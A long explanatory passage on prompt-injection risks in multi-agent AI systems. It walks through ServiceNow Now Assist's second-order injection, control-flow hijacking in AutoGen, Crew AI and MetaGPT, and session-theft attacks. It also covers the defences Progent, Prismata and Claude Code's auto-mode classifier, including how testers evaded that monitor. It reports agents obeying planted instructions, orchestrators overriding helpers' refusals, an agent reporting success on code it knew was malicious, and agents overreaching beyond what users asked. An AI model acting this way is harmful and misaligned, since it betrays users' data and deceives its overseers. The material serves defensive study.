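L3M refuses to start a helper with more permissions than its parent, but an agent doesn't need to start a stronger helper if it can call one that already exists. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described such a case in Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. An agent meant to read and summarise support tickets followed an instruction planted in one of them and enlisted a second agent that could edit records. The attacker obtained the contents of a ticket they had no right to open.

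AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello calls this *second-order prompt injection*. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* explains that the attack works through data the agents process, which makes it a kind of indirect prompt injection. Here the attacker and the victim have accounts on the same system, but with different rights. The attacker puts text in a stored record, and the victim's agent later reads it.

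### How the agents found each other

Now Assist agents can work together even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another agent that can help. AppOmni lists three conditions for this *agent discovery*, all of which the default settings met:

- The language model had to support discovery, as both of the models on offer did.
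- The agents had to be in the same team. Now Assist automatically grouped all agents that an administrator published to the same chat assistant.
- The agent that would help had to be discoverable, and Now Assist marked every agent as discoverable when an administrator published it.

The attack also needed tools set to run autonomously, meaning without asking the user for permission. Each tool has its own setting for this, which AppOmni doesn't count among the three defaults that connected the agents. In a later post, AppOmni says the stronger agent's tool for creating records was set to ask for permission by default.

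### From a planted ticket to another agent's tools

Costello used two agents that came with ServiceNow's product. The weaker one could read support tickets and summarise them. The stronger one, the Record Management agent, could read, create and update records in a large group of tables that included the tickets. He published both to a chat assistant that only an administrator could use. He also created an account with few rights, which could file tickets but couldn't read other people's.

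The attack then went as follows:

1. The low-privileged user files a ticket with an instruction in its description.
2. The administrator asks the weaker agent to deal with that ticket.
3. The weaker agent reads the description and treats the instruction as part of its task. It has no tool for updating records, so it needs help.
4. The Orchestrator searches the team and finds the Record Management agent.
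5. The Record Management agent copies the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket.
6. The attacker opens their own ticket and reads the copy.

ServiceNow's prompt injection filter was on throughout. According to ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian*, the filter is a model trained on known techniques, such as role playing and orders to ignore other instructions, and it may miss some attempts. It could easily miss an instruction that looks like one more step in handling a ticket.

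In this test, the attacker could read the restricted text because an agent wrote it into a record that the attacker could open. No data left the company's ServiceNow system. A designer who checks an agent for Willison's lethal trifecta might look only for web requests and email, and miss this route. Meta's Rule of Two covers it because the rule's third property includes changing state.

In other tests, Costello got agents to send data out by email and to give a malicious user the administrator role, which lets that user continue an attack without the agents.

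AppOmni showed that the attack was possible but didn't report how many attempts failed, so its findings don't establish how often the attack would work. MIT's AI Agent Index classifies the findings as risk research rather than an incident report.

### Whose rights the stronger agent used

Both agents acted with the administrator's rights. By default, a Now Assist agent runs as a "dynamic user", taking on the identity of whoever or whatever invoked it. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, the invoker can be a person, an automatic trigger, a workflow or a parent agent. The administrator's identity therefore passed from the first agent to the second.

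The agent's access did not depend on the rights of the person who wrote the ticket. ServiceNow's access rules blocked the attacker from opening the restricted ticket directly. They also worked as configured when the Record Management agent opened it, because the agent was using the rights of an administrator, who may read any ticket. The agent was a confused deputy, meaning that it used one person's rights to carry out another person's instruction.

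If the low-privileged user had invoked the same agents, the stronger one would have had only that user's rights, and the access rules would have kept it out of the restricted ticket. The attack is therefore more valuable when the person who triggers it has more rights, and an administrator who uses an agent even for a trivial job, such as sorting tickets, exposes far more than a junior colleague who does the same.

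An agent can also run as an "AI user", a dedicated account with fixed roles. This can reduce the danger if the account has only the roles the agent needs, because the agent then gains no extra rights when an administrator invokes it. But ServiceNow also recommends AI users for agents that need more rights than the people who invoke them. If another agent can enlist an agent of this kind, even a junior employee's ticket could lead to actions the employee has no right to take.

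### The right to call other agents is authority

An agent's authority includes the tools and network access of every agent it can call. The weaker ServiceNow agent had a short tool list, but it could update records through the Orchestrator. An administrator who reviewed only the agent's own tools would have judged it almost harmless.

To count the authority properly, let *T*(*b*) be the tools that agent *b* holds. Let *R*(*a*) be the set of agents that *a* can reach through any chain of permitted calls, including *a* itself. The tools available to an attacker who hijacks *a* are then at most

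*E*(*a*) = the union of *T*(*b*) for all *b* in *R*(*a*).

This is an upper limit because an agent may refuse a request or misunderstand it. A careful designer will still assume that each agent does what another agent asks.

Suppose the print shop now has three agents. The reader agent opens notes that customers attach to their orders, the records agent looks up and edits customer records, and the mail agent sends email. Anyone who places an order can plant an instruction in a note. Each agent could call either of the other two, which makes six possible calls, and the table compares three sets of rules for them.

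| Agent | Its own tools | Tools it can reach if all six calls are allowed | Tools it can reach if the reader may call the records agent, and the records agent may call the mail agent | Tools it can reach if only the records agent may call the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Open notes | All | All | Open notes |
| Records agent | Look up and edit records | All | Look up and edit records, send email | All |
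| Mail agent | Send email | All | Send email | Send email |

If the agents can call one another freely, a hijacked reader can get the customer list from the records agent and have the mail agent send it to a stranger. This gives the reader the permissions of the whole group, even though it was assigned only one tool.

The first fixed list forbids four of the six calls and still doesn't protect the customer list. The reader agent can't call the mail agent directly, but it can call the records agent, which can then have the mail agent send out the customer list. A designer has to trace every chain of calls to its end, because checking only the direct calls would miss this one.

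The second list also permits only two calls, and the reader can't make either. When the records agent needs information from a note, it calls the reader. If ordinary software enforces the list, a hijacked reader can only write its reply. That reply needs a narrow return channel because the records agent reads it and can reach every tool.

A drawback of this arrangement is that if a customer mentions a new delivery address in a note, the reader can't request an update from the records agent. The address is updated only if the records agent checks with the reader, unprompted, whether it has changed.

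ServiceNow's workflows offer part of this protection. According to ServiceNow's *Building AI Agents Guide*, a workflow's developer names its agents in a fixed list. The list determines which agents are in the team, but not which of them may call which others. If a workflow includes both the reader and the mail agent, one may still be able to call the other.

An action in Now Assist requires both a tool that can perform it and an identity with permission to do so. A company can therefore limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting either the tool calls or the identity's permissions.

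### ServiceNow's reply and its later changes

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello agreed that there was no software error to fix, and told The Hacker News that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow's position is consistent, since the administrator did have the right to read and copy the ticket. But the software never checked whether the administrator wanted to do so, and updating the documentation didn't add that check.

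After AppOmni reported a separate flaw in October 2025 that let outsiders impersonate users, ServiceNow removed the Record Management agent from customers' systems. This was the strong agent used in Costello's test, but AppOmni notes that customers can build equally powerful ones.

ServiceNow made a more general change in December 2025. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, writes that administrators must now set up *role masking* for agents that run as the user who invoked them. The administrator lists approved roles, and the agent gets only the ones the user also holds. A mask on a workflow also limits the agents inside it. An administrator with the right access can turn off the requirement for a particular agent, though ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* advises against it.

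Role masking would probably have stopped one of Costello's attacks but not another. An agent that manages tickets doesn't need the administrator role, so a sensible mask would prevent it from giving that role to anyone. But the agent does need to read and update tickets, so if its approved roles cover the restricted ticket, it could still copy that ticket's text into the attacker's ticket.

ServiceNow also made its access rules stricter. Starting with its Australia release, nobody can invoke an agent on a newly activated system until an administrator has created a rule that allows it. Companies that upgrade an existing system have to opt in. These rules restrict who may invoke an agent, not what the agent does afterwards, so they wouldn't have affected an attack that an authorised administrator triggered by accident.

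None of these changes stops Now Assist from grouping agents automatically or marking them as discoverable.

### Which link each setting cuts

AppOmni recommends that companies use supervised tools, separate teams and monitoring, and leave a certain override off. The table also lists ServiceNow's role masking and the option of not using discovery.

| Setting | Link that it cuts | What an attacker may still manage |
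|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode for powerful tools | Between the agent's decision and the action | An action that the user approves without checking |
| Autonomous override left off | None, but it keeps supervised tools supervised | Anything that autonomous tools can do |
| Separate teams for separate duties | Between the weak agent and the strong one | Anything that the weak agent's own team can do |
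| No agent discovery | Between the weak agent and the Orchestrator's search | Anything the weak agent can do with its own tools or through a fixed workflow |
| Role masking | Between the user's full rights and the agent | Anything that the approved roles permit |
| Monitoring | None, unless it blocks the action in time | An action that looks normal or finishes too quickly |

Supervised mode would have interrupted Costello's attack at the fifth step, when the Record Management agent was about to update the attacker's ticket. The administrator had asked only for help with that ticket, so a request to fill it with text from another one should look odd to them, though it may not if the prompt only asks for permission to update a ticket. As of September 2026, ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* still leaves the choice of mode to whoever sets up each tool.

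The override can undo that choice. AppOmni says that if an agent has at least one tool that runs autonomously, turning the override on makes all its tools do so. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* confirms that the override is off by default, so companies that have never changed it don't need to do anything.

Separate teams address the cause most directly, because the Orchestrator can't offer the weak agent a helper from outside its team. Agents on the same assistant join the same team by default, so an administrator could put the agents that read tickets on one assistant and those that edit records on another. Users would then have to switch between assistants, which gives administrators a reason to put all the agents back on one. AppOmni acknowledges that an attack can still succeed within a team.

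Turning off discovery was harder when AppOmni wrote about the attack, because both available models supported it. ServiceNow's reference lists a setting that stops its Virtual Agent chatbot from using any agents, which would prevent the attack there but also remove the agents' benefits.

AppOmni has a commercial interest in recommending monitoring. AppOmni (2025) announced a product called AgentGuard for ServiceNow on 19 November, and the article about Costello's findings promotes it repeatedly. The company says AgentGuard can block injections as well as report them, but the article gives no figure for how many it catches. The findings themselves are easier to trust because ServiceNow confirmed that the agents behaved as intended.

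A company can do a simple version of this monitoring itself. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used, and ServiceNow logs every tool run and keeps the logs for 13 months. If an agent updated a record during a task that called only for a summary, the company could easily find the update, although by then the attacker may have read the copied text.

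## An orchestrator that acted on what its helper had read

ServiceNow's software brought in a stronger agent because its ticket reader could not finish the task alone. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows that a planted instruction can reach a stronger agent even if the reader never asks for help. The reader reports what it found in a file or on a web page, and the orchestrator then tells another helper to run the attacker's code. In one set-up this happened in every trial. Limiting the whole system to the permissions each task needs would block many of these attacks, but it would help much less when the task itself involves running code from outside.

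### The agents and their jobs

The three researchers, from Cornell Tech, tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, which are open-source frameworks for building groups of agents, with settings close to the defaults. AutoGen's standard group has an orchestrator, a file reader, a web reader, a coder that writes programs and a code runner that executes them. The orchestrator picks the next helper after reading the previous one's report.

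AutoGen offers several ways to make that choice. Its Magentic-One orchestrator keeps a written record of progress, while Selector does the same job without one. In the round-robin version, the agents take turns in a fixed order.

An attack through a saved email attachment goes roughly like this:

1. The user asks what the file says.
2. The orchestrator tells the file reader to open it.
3. The file contains a program and a false error message, which presents running the program as the way to finish the job.
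4. The file reader reports the message.
5. The orchestrator tells the code runner to run the file.
6. The program gives the attacker control of the computer.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish the *data* agents exchange, such as file contents, from the *metadata*, such as error messages and progress reports. The orchestrator uses the metadata to decide what to do next. Both arrive as text in the same report, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

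### How often the attack worked

The main test used a web page that led the agents to download a file and then run it. For each combination of system and model, the researchers tried two wordings of the user's request with three styles of false error message, running each pairing ten times for a total of 60 runs. They altered the code runner to record attempts to run the file instead of running it.

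| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round-robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper gives average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent, but its AutoGen averages for web pages and local files seem to be swapped. The three AutoGen rows above have averages of 67, 70 and 77 per cent.

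For comparison, the researchers asked the same systems to read harmless files and pages, and the systems did so 86 to 100 per cent of the time. They also had the user ask directly for the malicious action. GPT-4o never carried it out and refused 72 per cent of the time, but systems built on it ran the attacker's program in 58 to 90 per cent of the web trials. The model evidently treated the action as harmful when a user requested it, but often did not when the same action looked like a step in opening a document.

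Three older injection templates succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack, which they call *control-flow hijacking*, differs from indirect prompt injection. But the attack still fits the usual definition, since its instruction arrives through outside data. The low rates show that those three templates were poorly suited to these systems, but not that the systems could resist injections in general.

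The attack was less reliable in other forms. In AutoGen, it succeeded 19 to 22 per cent of the time when one page held both the message and the program, and 27 to 36 per cent when the page showed the text only as an image.

### Why the reader's missing tool did not help

The reader couldn't run code, and it didn't have to call an agent that could. The orchestrator was allowed to give the code runner tasks, and it treated the reader's report as information about how to proceed. An administrator who traced every call the reader was allowed to make could therefore have judged the reader harmless.

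Triedman and colleagues describe the helpers as confused deputies, because they turn an attacker's request into what looks like a report from a trusted agent. The term fits the orchestrator at least as well, since it is the agent that uses the user's authority on the attacker's behalf.

The attack exploits the orchestrator's ability to adapt to errors. If a file really is in an unusual format, the reader should report that and the orchestrator should try another tool, so telling the orchestrator to ignore error messages would make it much less useful.

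Separating the agents worked far better in Cheng and Tsao's email test, but those attackers wrote their emails to fool a single agent. The false error messages targeted the agent that would read the report.

Helpers that noticed the danger did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code, so the file reader wrote some itself, with a comment warning against executing it, and the code runner executed it anyway. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and added warnings to the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (2025) found that orchestrators occasionally carried on after a helper had refused, in tests where the harmful request came from the user. A refusal by one helper is therefore a weak safeguard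 unless software enforces it on the other agents.

### Three ways for hostile text to reach a parent

A *hijacked helper* follows the planted instruction. It may misuse its own tools or write a report that steers its parent.

A helper can also pass on an injection just by reporting accurately. If the user asks what a file says and the file contains a false error message, the helper is right to include that message in its report. Training the helper to resist injections wouldn't help, because it isn't obeying one.

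Finally, *the orchestrator may read the hostile text itself*. It might open the page with its own tool, or the software might show it the helper's tool results. In the systems that Triedman and colleagues tested, each agent can see part of the others' history, so the orchestrator may see hostile text that the helper left out of its report. Their success rates don't separate the three cases.

| How the text reaches the parent | Effect of removing the helper's dangerous tools | Effect of limiting the helper's reply to fixed choices | Effect of limiting what the parent may do |
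|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked helper | Prevents direct harm by the helper | Keeps instructions out, but not false answers | Limits the harm |
| Faithful messenger | None | Keeps the text out | Limits the harm |
| Parent reads it | None | None | Limits the harm |

Two experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues with GPT-5.2 show the difference between a helper that is hijacked and one that only passes on what it read. In one, text in a public database was meant to make a database helper open a private database. Running CaMeL in each agent prevented this in all five trials, because the text couldn't add a step to the helper's plan. It didn't prevent the leak in the other experiment, the boundary-laundering attack described earlier, where the database helper only passed on what it read.

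### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are now old models, and a short literature search found no replication of the code-execution experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. The multi-CaMeL tests cover a similar failure on recent models, but they measure harmful actions other than code execution.

In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) used Crew AI to compare a single web agent with a group of specialists that together had the same tools. The specialists can delegate to one another directly, unlike sub-agents under a central orchestrator.

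One of their attacks also starts with an error message. The user asks the agent to buy something and, if anything goes wrong, to look online for known fixes and apply them. The shop's checkout reports an error, and an attacker's forum post recommends a "fix" that uploads the user's login session to the attacker's site. The group's shopping specialist asks a researcher for help, the researcher finds the post, and a file specialist saves the session data and uploads it. In a simpler attack, an email leads the agent to a fake Amazon login page, where it may enter the user's saved password.

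| Model | Session theft, single agent | Session theft, group | Password theft, single agent | Password theft, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% | 11% | 69% |

Each figure combines 36 runs, a third of them with extra security warnings in the prompts and a third with a reasoning mode switched on. Dividing the work made some models much easier to attack. Malla and Siby think this is partly because each specialist sees only a fragment of the task. For instance, the file specialist gets the request to upload a file without the context showing that the file contains login details.

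GPT-5.2 looks safer against session theft in a group, but probably because of mistakes rather than caution. In 22 of 26 failed attacks on the GPT groups, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. Warnings in the prompt reduced session theft to zero for the Sonnet 4.6 group but barely changed the result for the GPT-5.2 group. Newer models can still act on what another agent has read, and a warning that works for one model may not work for another.

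### Progent's list of permitted calls

Hostile text can reach the parent in several ways, so a more general remedy is to limit what the parent can do in each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with a *policy*, a list of rules about which tools the system may call and with what arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Ordinary software checks every call and blocks any that no rule allows.

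A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it sees any outside content. It can propose changes as the work proceeds. A program called an SMT solver, which checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then compares the old and new policies. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

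which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval.

Suppose the user asks an agent to do the jobs listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to find that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, so the agent needs approval for more tools. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model obeys and proposes a policy that permits sending email, the solver detects that this policy is broader, and the user can refuse it.

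The same method should stop the attack through a saved file. A request to see what the file says justifies permission to read the file but not to run it. The orchestrator could still assign the job to the code runner, but the software would block the call.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent with little change in utility. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. They also built an AutoGen group with a coordinator and six helpers. Applying one policy to the whole group stopped more than 95 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded without it. With Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, the rate for a single agent fell from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

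The main tests automatically approved every request for a wider policy, to imitate a careless user, so their low attack success rates don't depend on anyone spotting a malicious request. Keeping the first policy fixed reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6 per cent of proposed updates needed approval, which makes review more practical than confirming every tool call.

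*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hostile tool results may lead Progent to loosen its policy. The solver detects this, but a user who can't tell a necessary permission from a malicious one may approve the change anyway. The paper also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still put false claims in the answer the user reads.

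### How Prismata restricts a web agent

Rules about tool calls are harder to write for an agent that operates a browser. Its tools are actions such as "click element 101", and the same kind of click can buy a bow tie, post a reply or change a password. Software has to interpret the page to predict what a click will do, but the page may contain an attacker's text.

Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, describe a defence that decides, for each task, which parts of a page the agent may see and which it may use. It relies on the fact that a web page is a tree of nested elements. A reply button, for instance, may be inside a review, which is inside the reviews section. Before the agent sees the page, Prismata does the following:

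1. A model reads only the user's task and decides which kinds of content the agent needs, such as the site's own text, customer reviews or advertisements.
2. For each button, link or form field, another model looks at the task, the element and the elements that enclose it, and decides whether the task needs it. An instruction elsewhere on the page can't affect this decision.
3. A model works through the page from the outermost elements inwards and labels who wrote each part before seeing what is inside. Once it has labelled a section as customer reviews, nothing in that section can get a more trusted label.
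4. Ordinary software removes the content the agent doesn't need and disables the controls it shouldn't use. If the two sets of labels disagree about a control, the stricter one applies.

When Alice asks her agent to order a bow tie, Prismata should remove the reviews and disable the account settings. If she asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to see the reviews but still can't reply to them.

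Prismata can fail if an attacker's text encloses a control that an agent could click or fill in, and no heading or other cue comes before it. Villa and colleagues looked for this in a sample of 90,408 pieces of outside content from real pages. Only 1,086 enclosed a control, and 94 of those had no earlier cue. Language models labelled the sample, so the counts may include errors.

The main test used GPT-5.4 mini and three kinds of malicious pop-up. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 per cent and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 4.5 to 23.0 per cent. Without an attack, it lowered that share slightly, from 29.9 to 26.6 per cent. The agent wasn't very capable even without Prismata, so it's uncertain how much Prismata would hinder a better agent on harder tasks. Adaptive versions of the pop-ups, tried on 20 tasks, never succeeded against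 Prismata, though they succeeded 65 to 100 per cent of the time without it.

The extra model calls raised the cost of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though Prismata reused many of its labels. Villa and colleagues tested a single agent that read pages itself. They suggest that sub-agents could use the filtered pages too, but didn't test this.

### When the task needs the dangerous action

Suppose the owner of the print shop asks her assistant to install the driver for a new printer by following the instructions on the manufacturer's support page. The assistant needs permission to download and run a program. If she names the file and the website, a Progent policy can allow only that file from that site. If the assistant has to get the file's name from the page, anyone who can change the instructions can choose which program it runs. Prismata could hide a stranger's comment below the instructions,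 but it can't hide the instructions themselves because the assistant has to follow them.

Malla and Siby's shopping task has the same problem. The user told the agent to find fixes online and apply them, so a policy based on that request would have to allow some actions that a forum post recommends. Blocking uploads of login details would still help, because very few genuine fixes require uploading them.

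Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task already requires, such as a seller tricking an agent into preferring one product over another. Some of Progent's failures on ASB resembled such attacks, because the attacker's tools had names and descriptions that made them look relevant to the task. Villa and colleagues exclude fake reviews for the same reason. They also say that some tasks may need every kind of content and every control on a page, and suggest handing the untrusted part of such tasks to quarantined agents. The designer would then have to limit what those agents can send back, and the installation would still need an agent that can run the program.

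Running the program in a container, an isolated environment on the computer, can limit the damage. But Triedman and colleagues point out that a container often holds the passwords, calendars and files the agents need. In Crew AI with GPT-4o, instructions to collect personal data and send it out succeeded in 37 per cent of trials when they came from a local file and 27 per cent when they came from a web page. A container protects private data only if the data isn't inside it or the program has no way to send it out.

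A printer driver eventually has to run on the owner's computer, so a container isn't enough. It would be safer for software to check the file for the manufacturer's digital signature, using a key that didn't come from the support page. A planted instruction could still lead the orchestrator to install the wrong driver from the same manufacturer, but a program from anyone else would fail the check.

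## Claude Code, a broadly authorised agent that reads untrusted pages itself

Restricting sub-agents doesn't protect a parent agent from hostile text that it reads itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the parent often reads untrusted text directly. It holds the user's task and can open files, fetch web pages and run shell commands on a developer's computer, so in an ordinary session it has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Users can restrict its sub-agents, but the parent's main protection is *auto mode*, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Auto mode has done well in tests, but it can't guarantee that an injection will fail, and the harm from a successful one depends on limits that neither model controls.

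### What a sub-agent receives by default

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent normally starts without the earlier conversation or the files its parent has read. It gets a task written by the parent, its own standing instructions, a snapshot of the code repository's status, and the user's CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for a project. A *fork* instead inherits the whole conversation and the parent's exact tools. By default, Claude Code can start a fork on its own. If the parent has read a hostile page, the fork starts with that page in its context.

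Other sub-agents also get most of the parent's tools unless the user restricts them, including the shell, file editing, web fetching and any connections to outside services. Two built-in helpers for exploring and planning are limited to read-only tools.

A user who defines a helper can list the tools it may use or the tools it may not. These lists work on whole tools, so an entry that forbids one shell command removes the entire shell. To block only that command, the user can add a *deny rule*, which also applies to the parent, or a *hook*, which is a script that checks each call before it runs.

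Removing a helper's tools for editing and writing files doesn't make it read-only if it keeps the shell, because shell commands can also write files. One of Anthropic's examples, a "safe" research helper, lacks those tools but still has the shell.

Unlike L3M, Claude Code lets a helper have tools that its parent lacks. For example, a user can connect a database to one helper but not to the parent, which can then query the database only through the helper. Helpers can start other helpers, up to three levels below the parent by default. Anthropic advises withholding that ability from a reviewer that should stay read-only.

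The helper reports in free text. Before the parent reads the report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the program's own messages or mentions certain permission settings. It neutralises the imitations with a backslash and may add a warning line, but never removes anything. A header also tells the parent that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether the content is malicious and is no substitute for restricting what the helper can reach.

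### Why Anthropic replaced most approval prompts

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and that people who see many of them stop paying attention. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands.

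Users who were tired of permission prompts could instead use a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach but needs new settings for each new capability. They could also turn off the permission checks, which takes no effort but gives no protection. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic built auto mode as a middle course. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal wiki, dates the launch to 24 March 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes it as a research preview for the Team plan. Since 14 August, it has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. With some exceptions for sensitive files and commands, Claude Code now handles each action as follows:

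1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It ignores rules that allow any shell command, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the review.
2. It allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder. Anthropic's reason is that developers can inspect those edits through version control, and reviewing each one would slow down routine work.
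3. It sends everything else to a *classifier*, a separate model that decides whether to allow or block the action. This includes most shell commands and requests to start a sub-agent.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage checks that action again, reasoning step by step. Most actions pass the first stage, which saves Anthropic the cost of the slower reasoning.

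At launch, the classifier read only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's messages so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming the user had already approved something. It removed tool results because they can contain hostile text. Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs tool results, since sending passwords to an unknown address is wrong whatever page prompted it.

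According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also reads the CLAUDE.md files and no longer receives read-only lookups such as file searches. If a project comes from a stranger, the stranger's text could reach the classifier through the project's CLAUDE.md file.

Removing tool results also hides where a value came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent found in a search from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to injection.

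The agent still reads every tool result, so a separate check scans each one first. If something looks like an injection, the check leaves it in the result but adds a warning telling the agent to be suspicious and keep to the user's request.

Anthropic argues that the two checks are much stronger together. An attacker has to get past the scan and then make the agent request an action that looks safe and authorised to a model that never read the page. This is an advantage, but both checks depend on a model's judgement.

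### The checks on delegated work

In auto mode, Claude Code reviews a helper's work at three points. The first is before the helper starts, when the classifier reads its task and can block it. Anthropic added this check because a helper treats its parent's request as the user's, which is also the weakness behind boundary laundering in CaMeL. A classifier that reads only the helper's conversation may therefore misclassify a harmful task as authorised by the user. Such a task is easier to catch when the parent writes it.

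While the helper works, the classifier applies the same rules to it as to the parent, and Claude Code ignores any looser permission mode in the helper's definition. When the helper finishes, the classifier reviews its work and its report, because a page may have hijacked the helper after it received a harmless task.

If the classifier finds something suspicious in this last check, Claude Code puts a security warning at the top of the report and delivers it anyway. Anthropic doesn't explain this choice, but a likely reason is that discarding the report after a false alarm could waste hours of legitimate work.

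The warning leaves any planted instruction in the parent's context. The parent may ignore the instruction, and the classifier still reviews the parent's later actions, but the warning does not restrict what the sub-agent can return. In Jacob and colleagues' design, the software would reject the text before the parent read it.

### Missed actions and inattentive people

Anthropic has published several evaluations of auto mode, and most of them don't measure prompt injection.

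| Test | Sample | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% blocked by mistake | How often auto mode interrupts legitimate work |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | 17% missed | Harmful initiative by an agent that no attacker has misled |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed | Recognition of data theft, whatever caused it |
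| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed by auto mode, 86.4% by testers | Auto mode compared with people approving prompts |
| Commissioned injection test | 720 attempts on each model | None succeeded | The model and auto mode together, against fixed injections |

The first three rows come from tests with an earlier classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its second stage reduced mistaken blocks from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but raised the miss rate on overreaching actions from 6.6 to 17 per cent. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the current rates may differ.

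The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. A miss rate of 17 per cent means that about nine of them were missed. Because the sample is so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than having no checks, but says it may be worse than a person who carefully reviews every action.

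The study with 1,053 testers suggests that few people review so carefully. A research company hired them to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 times (13.6 per cent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

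Auto mode caught 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers caught 6 that auto mode allowed, so both must have missed the other 110, or about one in ten. Testers also became less careful during long sessions, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

These people had little to lose from a bad decision because they weren't working on their own code, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and an attacker may choose one that looks routine.

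Anthropic found a smaller advantage for auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison can't establish how much of the difference auto mode caused.

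Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to defeat the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the project. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had kept some attacks secret, and after the changes auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed. This suggests that the changes did more than block known examples.

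### What 0 successes in 720 attempts measures

Anthropic commissioned the injection test from Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The same models did almost as well without auto mode. With permission checks off, their average attack success rate was 0.09 per cent, or about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. A fall from 2 to 0 is too small to show that auto mode helped, so the result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resisted these attacks.

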